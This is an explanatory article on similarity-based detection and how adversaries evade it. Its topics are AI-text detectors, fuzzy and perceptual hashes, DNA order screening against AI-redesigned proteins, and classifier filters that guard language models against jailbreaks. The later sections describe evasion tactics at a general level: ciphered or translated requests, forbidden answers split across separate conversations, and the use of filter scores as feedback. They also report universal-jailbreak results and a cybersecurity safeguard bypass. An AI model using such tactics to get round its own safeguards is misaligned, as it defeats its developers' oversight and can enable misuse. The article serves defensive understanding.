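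Evasion also makes a detector's flags less reliable, even if its error rate on human writing stays the same. Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, of which a language model wrote 1,000. A detector that catches 90 percent of machine text and flags 1 percent of human text will flag 900 machine-written essays and 90 human ones, so about 9 percent of its flags are false. If students run half of the machine-written essays through a humanizer that reduces detection to 4 percent, the detector catches only 470 of the 1,000, and the false share rises to 16 percent. If they run all of them through it, 69 percent of the flags are false.

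Karr and colleagues recommend that institutions never treat a score as sufficient evidence of misconduct. They suggest looking at drafts and revision histories, and asking authors to explain their work.

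## Defenses that tolerate a limited amount of change

The retrieval detector for machine-written text flags anything similar enough to a stored text, even if it isn't an exact copy. Many other defenses also allow inexact matches. They measure the distance between a new item and each known harmful one, and report a match if the distance is at most *r*, the similarity threshold. Exact matching is the case where *r* = 0.

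If *d* is the distance, the defender catches every variant of the harmful item *x* if

*d*(*x*, *a*(*x*)) ≤ *r*, for every *a* in *A*.

Avoiding false positives also requires every harmless item to be farther than *r* from *x*. To be detected, the variants no longer have to share any particular passage, but each must stay close to the original.

### What a larger threshold costs

The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. Suppose the known harmful item is `10110010`.

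| New item | What it is | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| `10110011` | Variant | 1 |
| `10010011` | Variant | 2 |
| `10111110` | Harmless | 2 |
| `01100101` | Variant | 6 |

With *r* = 1, the defender catches only the first variant. With *r* = 2, the defender also catches the second, but flags the harmless item too. The last variant moves the original's first digit to the end. This single step changes six of the eight digits, so the defender would need *r* = 6 to catch it.

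The number of strings of *n* bits within distance *r* of a given string is

C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *r*),

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* bits to change. For eight bits, the threshold covers 9 of the 256 possible strings at *r* = 1, 37 at *r* = 2, 93 at *r* = 3 and 247 at *r* = 6. By then it flags nearly everything.

Longer strings can tolerate more changes without producing many chance matches. With 64 bits and *r* = 8, a random string has about a 1 in 3.6 billion chance of matching. But harmless items aren't random, as Kephart found with program code, so defenders have to measure the false positive rate on real material.

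### Fuzzy hashes for files

The distance between two ordinary hashes says nothing about how similar the files are. A fuzzy hash changes only a little when the file changes a little. The best-known program for computing them, ssdeep, grew out of a spam detector, and Jesse Kornblum published the method in 2006, according to Forensics Wiki's *Context triggered piecewise hashing*. *An evaluation of forensic similarity hashes* (2011) describes three steps:

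1. Cut the file into pieces at places that depend on its content, as Autograph did with worm traffic.
2. Compute a very short hash of each piece.
3. Join the short hashes into one string.

The program then compares two such strings by edit distance. In a toy version, each word is a piece and its first letter is the piece's hash. "The meeting is on Tuesday at noon" becomes `TMIOTAN`. "The meeting is on Friday at noon" becomes `TMIOFAN`, which is only one edit away even though the day has changed. "On Tuesday the meeting is at noon" becomes `OTTMIAN`, which is four edits away even though it means the same as the original. Reordering a program's code can similarly make ssdeep treat two working copies as unrelated.

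TLSH, a newer fuzzy hash from the security company Trend Micro, depends less on the order of a file's contents. It slides a five-byte window along the file, counts how often various three-byte combinations occur, and records which counts are high and which are low. Moving a passage affects only the few combinations at its edges. In *TLSH*, Oliver, Cheng and Chen (2013) tested it on 8,766 pairs of related files and 55,822 pairs of unrelated ones.

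| Flag pairs with a distance below | Related pairs detected | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 32.2% | 0.002% |
| 40 | 49.6% | 0.07% |
| 50 | 65.3% | 0.52% |
| 70 | 83.6% | 1.84% |
| 100 | 94.5% | 6.43% |
| 150 | 98.1% | 24.33% |

At its loosest setting, ssdeep detected 31.2 percent of the related pairs and wrongly matched 0.1 percent of the unrelated pairs. TLSH detected more at a similar false positive rate, but its developers ran the test, and more than 90 percent of the related pairs were altered text files. The three malware families had 20 files each, so they contributed only 570 related pairs.

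The percentages also apply to single comparisons, but a scanner compares each file with every entry on its list. If these rates held for a list of 10,000 malicious files, a harmless file would match about 643 of them at a threshold of 100. At a threshold of 30, it would have only about an 18 percent chance of matching any of them, but the scanner would miss two thirds of the related files.

Analysts therefore use fuzzy hashes mostly to sort files rather than to block them. Virus Bulletin's *Optimizing ssDeep for use at scale* (2015) describes an investigation that had far too many samples to examine by hand and used ssdeep to find those that probably belonged to the same family. A wrong match in such work wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time. The ssdeep Project warns that two matching files may be unrelated and tells users to check every pair. By 2025, TLSH had become a standard tool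 for grouping malware and tracking campaigns, according to *Trie Correcting TLSH scalability claims for large dataset malware forensics* (2025).

Neither hash helps much against a mutation engine that encrypts the file, because the variant can be as far from the original as an unrelated program is. The defender has to decrypt the file before measuring its distance from the original.

### Perceptual hashes for images

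Online platforms need to recognise known illegal images even after someone has resized or compressed them, which changes most of the bytes but hardly affects what people see. Perceptual hashing assigns similar hashes to images that look alike. Examples include Microsoft's PhotoDNA, Facebook's PDQ and NeuralHash, which Apple announced in 2021 for finding known images of child sexual abuse.

NeuralHash works in two stages. A neural network first turns the picture into a vector that describes its visual features. The second stage divides the space of possible vectors with a set of planes, and each plane contributes one bit, depending on which side of it the vector lies. If the planes are random and two vectors are *θ* degrees apart, the hashes differ on average in a share

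*θ*/180

of their bits. With 100 planes, two versions of a picture whose vectors are 9 degrees apart would differ in about five bits. Two pictures whose vectors are at right angles would differ in about 50.

This works if a change that looks small also moves the vector only a little, but neural networks don't guarantee that. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) found that slight alterations and some ordinary edits could change a picture's NeuralHash and so prevent a match. An altered picture could also receive the hash of a different one.

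Exact hashes practically rule out forced matches like these. With a perceptual hash, an adversary might send someone an innocent-looking picture that gets the recipient reported. Having a person review each match before the platform acts reduces the harm, but the reviewer never sees the pictures that the hash missed.

### Guarantees inside a radius

Classifiers have a related weakness. In 2014, researchers showed that a change too small for people to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Certified robustness rules this out within a stated distance. A certificate of radius *r* for an input *x* proves that the classifier *f* gives

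*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) whenever *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *r*.

A classifier with two measurements shows where such a number can come from. Suppose it flags an item if

3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 10

is positive. An item with *x*₁ = 4 and *x*₂ = 2 scores 10. The score falls fastest if the adversary reduces *x*₁ and *x*₂ in the ratio 3 to 4, and it then falls by √(3² + 4²) = 5 for each unit of distance. The adversary therefore has to move the item at least 10/5 = 2 units to escape, and the classifier will flag everything closer than that. Neural networks are much harder to analyse, so a provable radius for one is often smaller than the true one.

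The certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same for every change to *x* within the radius, including changes nobody has thought of. No test on samples can guarantee this. The certificate guarantees nothing beyond the radius, and it doesn't show that the answer is correct. If the classifier is wrong about *x*, it makes the same mistake on everything within the radius.

### Whether attackers stay inside the radius

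Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that real attackers seldom have a reason to make only small changes. They criticised well over fifty papers that defended classifiers against an adversary who receives a randomly chosen image and may alter it only up to a fixed distance. Many of the papers presented this as a security problem, but Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a convincing case of an attacker whose changes had to be undetectable.

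Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or add a wide border to avoid a copyright filter, because viewers want to see the match and will put up with the changes. A spammer can design an image from scratch, so it doesn't have to resemble an original. Malware has to keep working, but its author can change any amount of code, and Gilmer and colleagues cite polymorphic viruses as an example. Knocking over a stop sign is easier than subtly altering it to fool a self-driving car and requires no knowledge of machine learning, but papers in the field often described the subtle attack.

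An attacker who is free to submit any image may not need to change one, and can keep trying ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues point out that many defenses against small changes increased the error rate on ordinary images, which made this attack easier.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defense then available for a standard set of handwritten digits. Its designers had trained it to withstand a change of up to 0.3 in the brightness of every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody had broken it under those rules. When Gilmer and colleagues left each digit clearly readable but changed the background as much as they liked, the defense failed every time. When they drew a line across the image at a random angle, they needed a median of six attempts to cause an error. The classifier is long out of date, but a modern one certified against changes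 of up to 0.3 per pixel would also have no guarantee against these changes.

A larger radius wouldn't have solved the problem, because one large enough to include the altered images would also have included pictures of other digits. Similarly, people hardly notice when a picture shifts by one pixel, but nearly every pixel may change, like the digits in the bit string above.

Ian Goodfellow, who helped introduce the bounded problem and was also one of Gilmer's co-authors, defends studying it. He and his earlier colleagues meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. An image very close to a picture of a 7 still shows a 7, so a researcher can test millions of altered images without anyone looking at them. With larger changes, a person has to judge whether the image still shows the same thing. Goodfellow also considers such work useful basic research that may later help with security.

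That is a good reason to study small changes, but the results up to 2018 gave it less support than Goodfellow had hoped. Finding the worst change within a radius is NP-hard in general, and later researchers showed that 18 published defenses were weaker than claimed. Certificates address this difficulty because they don't depend on how well someone searched for an attack. The other hope was that solutions would carry over to less restricted attackers, but Gilmer and colleagues report that they apparently had not. They suggest testing a defense against families of changes that its designers didn't use in training, such as new backgrounds or rotations. Such a test gives no guarantee, but it resembles a defender's first encounter with an unfamiliar mutation engine.

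### Screening DNA orders

A similarity threshold works best when the content limits how much an adversary can change it. Proteins may be such a case, because changing one too much usually destroys its function. Companies that synthesize custom DNA compare each order with known dangerous sequences, and someone reviews any order whose similarity exceeds a set threshold. The companies also check who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains.

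*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI design software could produce variants that this screening would miss. The researchers generated about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins (Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*) and submitted them to four screening systems. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares the redesign to rewording a sentence while keeping its meaning.

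| | Before the software update | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original proteins | Nearly all flagged | |
| AI-redesigned variants | Thousands missed, with results differing between systems | About 97% flagged |

The update mainly improved detection of variants that seemed more likely to keep their function. The researchers estimated that likelihood by computer because they didn't produce any of the proteins, so it is unclear how many of the 76,000 would have worked, or whether any of the missed 3 percent would have. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* that laboratory tests would be an important reality check, but that treaties against biological weapons might prohibit them. Critics quoted in heise's *Study* raised the same limitation and noted that making a dangerous protein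 still takes considerable expertise.

A later laboratory study used harmless proteins instead. According to *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), the study suggests that the design software tested may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and differ enough to escape the updated screening. If so, the working variants mostly lie within *r*, at least for now. Text is different, since a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning.

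In the same 2026 paper, Wittmann and colleagues tested the updated systems on short stretches of redesigned sequences. Two of the four recognised them reliably down to 50 nucleotides, the letters of DNA. Of the other two, one missed too many redesigned sequences and the other flagged too many harmless ones, though newer versions of both did better. The researchers conclude that updated screening is effective against widely used design software. Several of them work for companies that make or use these systems, but they also say the systems will fail if someone learns to design working proteins with very little similarity to known ones.

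Lowering the required similarity would catch more distant variants, but false alarms are already common. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a study of BLAST, the standard program for finding similar sequences, in which an average of 34 percent of results wrongly indicated a similarity to something dangerous. Real attempts at misuse seem to be extremely rare. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large synthesis company, told WBHM that it had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. Almost every alarm therefore concerns a legitimate customer, and each one takes time to review.

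### Rules for screening

In a 2024 framework, the US government asks that screening systems recognise dangerous sequences of 200 nucleotides or more, and recommends that they recognise sequences as short as 50 by October 2026. The UK, New Zealand and the EU have also put forward guidance or legislation, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*. A consortium formed in 2025 is compiling a shared list of sequences that every system should catch, because government lists name organisms and toxins rather than sequences.

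In the United States, bill S.3741 would make screening mandatory. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Homology Trap* (2026) forecasts that the bill will advance in 2026 and 2027, and warns that a legal requirement to check similarity could leave a system "compliant on paper, porous in practice". A law that prescribed one method could also make it harder for companies to adopt a better one.

Researchers are trying to develop screening that predicts what a sequence does. Antivirus companies could run a suspect program in an emulator, but DNA companies have no simulated cell in which to run an order. For longer sequences, software can predict the protein's shape and compare it with those of known dangerous proteins. A short sequence may not contain enough information for this prediction, so a reviewer would also need to consider the customer and their other orders. According to Wittmann and colleagues,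 none of the early function-based systems was ready for real orders in July 2026.

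## Filters on what AI models read and write

Companies that run language models also screen their customers' requests. Unlike DNA companies, they can check the finished product too, because the model's answers pass through their servers before reaching the customer. Their main concern is jailbreaks, which are ways of presenting a request that get a model to give help its developer meant to withhold.

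### What a filter has to read

The simplest filter is a word list. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call this syntactic filtering because it checks only for a pattern. Semantic filtering judges what the text means.

Word lists had already failed against misspellings and substitute words meant for human readers, and a language model can interpret many more disguises than most people can. Business Standard's *Explained* mentions translations, coded language and requests that develop over several messages. A model that works in 50 languages can interpret "The meeting is on Tuesday at noon" in any of them. It may also be able to interpret `Uif nffujoh jt po Uvftebz bu oppo`, which replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet. There are 26!, or about 4 × 10^26, ways to substitute the letters of the alphabet for one another, though a model can't decode most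 of them without help. "Same time, one day later" could also refer to any meeting, depending on the earlier messages, so no list of forbidden sentences could cover it.

Providers therefore use trained classifiers, usually smaller language models that score how harmful a text is. An input classifier scores the prompt, an output classifier scores the answer, and an exchange classifier scores both together.

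### Training on machine-made variants

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, described its filters in January 2025. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain how the company trains them:

1. People write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals.
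2. A language model without safety training writes prompts and answers of both kinds.
3. Software translates, paraphrases and disguises these examples, often in several ways at once.
4. A language model also invents new jailbreak attempts.
5. An input classifier and an output classifier learn from the results. The output classifier updates its score with each new piece of the answer and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold.

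Anthropic has its own mutation engine and can generate labelled variants before any attacker uses them, whereas antivirus analysts had to wait for a virus and then work out what its engine could produce. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers generally detected more when the training data included more kinds of variation. The classifiers also stay on the company's servers, so attackers can't take them apart, just as analysts couldn't examine the engine behind server-side polymorphism.

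The engine produces only the kinds of variants that its designers thought of or that a model invents. To see whether the classifiers could recognize other kinds, the researchers tested them on attempts with disguises absent from the training data. A model with the classifiers blocked more than 95 percent of these attempts, compared with 14 percent without them. The classifiers refused an additional 0.38 percent of ordinary conversations, or 19 in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

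Anthropic had offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an earlier prototype, meaning one that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, though the true figure could be as low as about 3,200. None of their 113 reports showed answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. The strong test result and the acceptable refusal rate therefore come from different systems. In a later summary, Anthropic mentions that a bounty program for this generation of classifiers did produce one universal jailbreak.

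### Reading both sides of the exchange

Further testing showed that a prompt and an answer could each look harmless to a filter that read them separately. For example, "The day after Monday" reveals nothing unless the reader knows that the question was about a secret meeting. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced an exchange classifier, which checks each part of the answer against the prompt. It required 50 percent more computation than the earlier pair of classifiers, so the researchers looked for a way to use it less often.

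Their solution resembles the antivirus scanners that examined only suspicious programs at length. A check that takes little compute runs on every exchange, and a more intensive one runs on the exchanges that the first check flags. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first checks whether the exchange is about a sensitive subject, such as biology.

In Anthropic's final version, the first check is a linear probe. A language model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Training averages over 16 tokens so that a single suspicious word doesn't count as evidence that the whole answer is harmful. In the paper's example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, some 21,000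 times as many.

The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25. With a threshold of zero, the exchange would go through even though the probe alone would have blocked it.

The table compares four versions. A serious vulnerability is a method that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

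| System | Relative computing cost | Attempts to break it | Serious vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is convincing. The improvement in security is less certain, because the last system received far fewer attempts than the first. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average. If the attempts were independent, they would have produced one or none about 12 percent of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final refusal rate with the 0.38 percent from 2025, but their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only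 0.073 percent, so most of that improvement didn't come from the new design.

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, though it took considerable effort.

### Whether a filter can judge meaning

Glukhov and colleagues argue that semantic filtering can't provide a guarantee, however good the classifier is. Their first argument concerns answers that contain programs. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A filter therefore can't always tell whether a program is harmful. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem, like other undecidability results, doesn't strictly apply to real computers.

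Their second argument also covers answers of limited length. Suppose the user and the model can share any code, so that "Bring an umbrella" might stand for "The meeting is on Tuesday". A filter that sees only "Bring an umbrella" can't detect whether the user has such a code. Since any permitted answer could stand for a forbidden one, a filter can stop every forbidden meaning only by blocking every answer.

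An exchange classifier avoids one assumption of this proof, because the user has to explain the code to the model and the classifier can read the explanation. Glukhov and colleagues say that the second result doesn't apply to filters that consider the prompt as well as the answer. They also leave out filters that use the model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does.

Like the theorems about viruses, these proofs rule out only a filter that never makes a mistake. A filter that is allowed some errors can refuse anything that looks like a code, though it will also refuse harmless puzzles.

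Disguising a request can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions under two disguises that had worked against the older filters. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one and to 32.3 percent with the other. A request that gets past the filter but produces wrong answers isn't a working variant. The researchers took the large difference between the two disguises as a sign that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

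Even an imperfect filter may stop a project that requires many correct answers. In a simplified calculation by Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer for each step. If the project needs detailed answers for ten steps and the chances are independent, the attacker succeeds with a probability of 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. With a universal jailbreak, the chances are not independent, because a method that works for one step will probably work for the rest. Anthropic's tests therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

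Glukhov and colleagues also argue that a user can ask for the harmless parts of a forbidden answer in separate conversations and combine them afterwards, which is a harder objection to answer. Someone trying to learn when a secret meeting takes place might ask in one conversation which day the caterers are coming and in another when the room will be busy. Neither answer reveals the time by itself, and a filter that checks one conversation at a time can't detect the connection, however accurately it interprets the text. But the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. A model that can print every letter of the alphabet has not revealed a secret text, because only someone who already knows the text can put the letters in order. The danger is greatest when the user knows how the parts fit together but lacks some of them.

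### Limiting attempts and feedback

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat filtering as a security problem and add controls on who may use a model and how. An attacker who tested malware privately could try any number of times, but a language model's provider sees every attempt and can act on it.

Suppose that each disguised request has a 1 percent chance of getting through, like the malware variants in the earlier example. If the provider closes an account after five blocked requests, the chance of success per account is

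1 − 0.99^5 = 4.9 percent,

so the attacker needs about 20 accounts. That is a serious obstacle if each account requires a verified identity, and a minor one if it requires only a new email address. The provider must also avoid banning customers whose ordinary work keeps triggering the filter.

Feedback matters as much as the number of attempts. A combination lock with five dials of ten digits has 100,000 settings, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 50 attempts. A filter that reveals its numerical score gives attackers similar help, and much more information than a plain refusal, because they can see whether each change brings them closer to the threshold.

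An attacker may not learn much from the answer itself either, because someone without scientific training often can't judge whether a detailed answer is correct. Sharma and colleagues told their testers which answers met the standard for success and let them try again, which is more help than a real attacker would usually get.

A provider could go further and conceal that the filter has intervened, but this also misleads honest users. Anthropic did this with one Claude Fable 5 safeguard that covered work on developing advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reports that the company apologised after criticism and decided to make the safeguard visible, warning that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

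The most direct way to counter requests split into harmless parts is to monitor across conversations, which requires the provider to keep what people write. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days to study jailbreaks and shut down successful ones. In a statement published in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), the company says that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers". In the earlier model, monitoring shortens *v*, the time during which an attacker can use a jailbreak. It doesn't help if the attacker already has what they wanted or asked different companies for different parts.

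### How filters held up in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the time an expert needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI attributes such increases to developers' investment in safeguards, not to more capable models. His team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but about ten minutes to jailbreak it for other harmful subjects.

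Fable 5 shows how much a provider may have to block to get stronger protection. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government restricted access after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws. The company had set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as what it calls a safety margin, so that someone who got slightly past the filter would reach only those requests. After the bypass was reported, the company trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupted more routine programming. Like a detection rate for one virus,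 that figure applies to a single known technique and doesn't show how well the classifier handles others.

The margin was even wider in biology, where Anthropic initially blocked almost every question and passed it to a less capable model. Within about two months, it rewrote the constitution, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this reduced these blocks by about 85 percent in the company's own tests. The filter still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't yet rely on the model. Early company figures in Daily Excelsior's *Anthropic Ships Its Most Powerful Model With Built-In Refusals* suggest that up to 5 percent of all Fable 5 sessions switched to the weaker model. That is far more than the 0.05 percent in the January paper, but the earlier figure is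 a share of requests rather than sessions, and Fable 5's filters cover more subjects.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports large differences between companies in independent tests. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, built a mutation engine for prompts, a program that combines more than 60 publicly known jailbreak techniques. It tested each of four models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen with expert guidance.

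| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Even if none is found in 1,000 random combinations, as many as about three in 1,000 could still work, at 95 percent confidence. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI says that it held some attacks back and that a skilled attacker who learned from each result could do better. The costs therefore apply to this engine and not to every attacker, but they are still useful for comparing the four models because all of them faced the same tests.

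In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that affect cybersecurity. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale gives each jailbreak zero to three points for how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Capability gain matters most, so a bypass that only reproduces what weaker models can do would score low. Anthropic argued that the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension was of this kind.

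A filter on one company's servers can't stop someone from taking a refused request to a less protected model. Open-weight models are even harder to protect because people can download them, run them on computers they control, and leave out the filter. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI has seen less progress in safeguarding these models.
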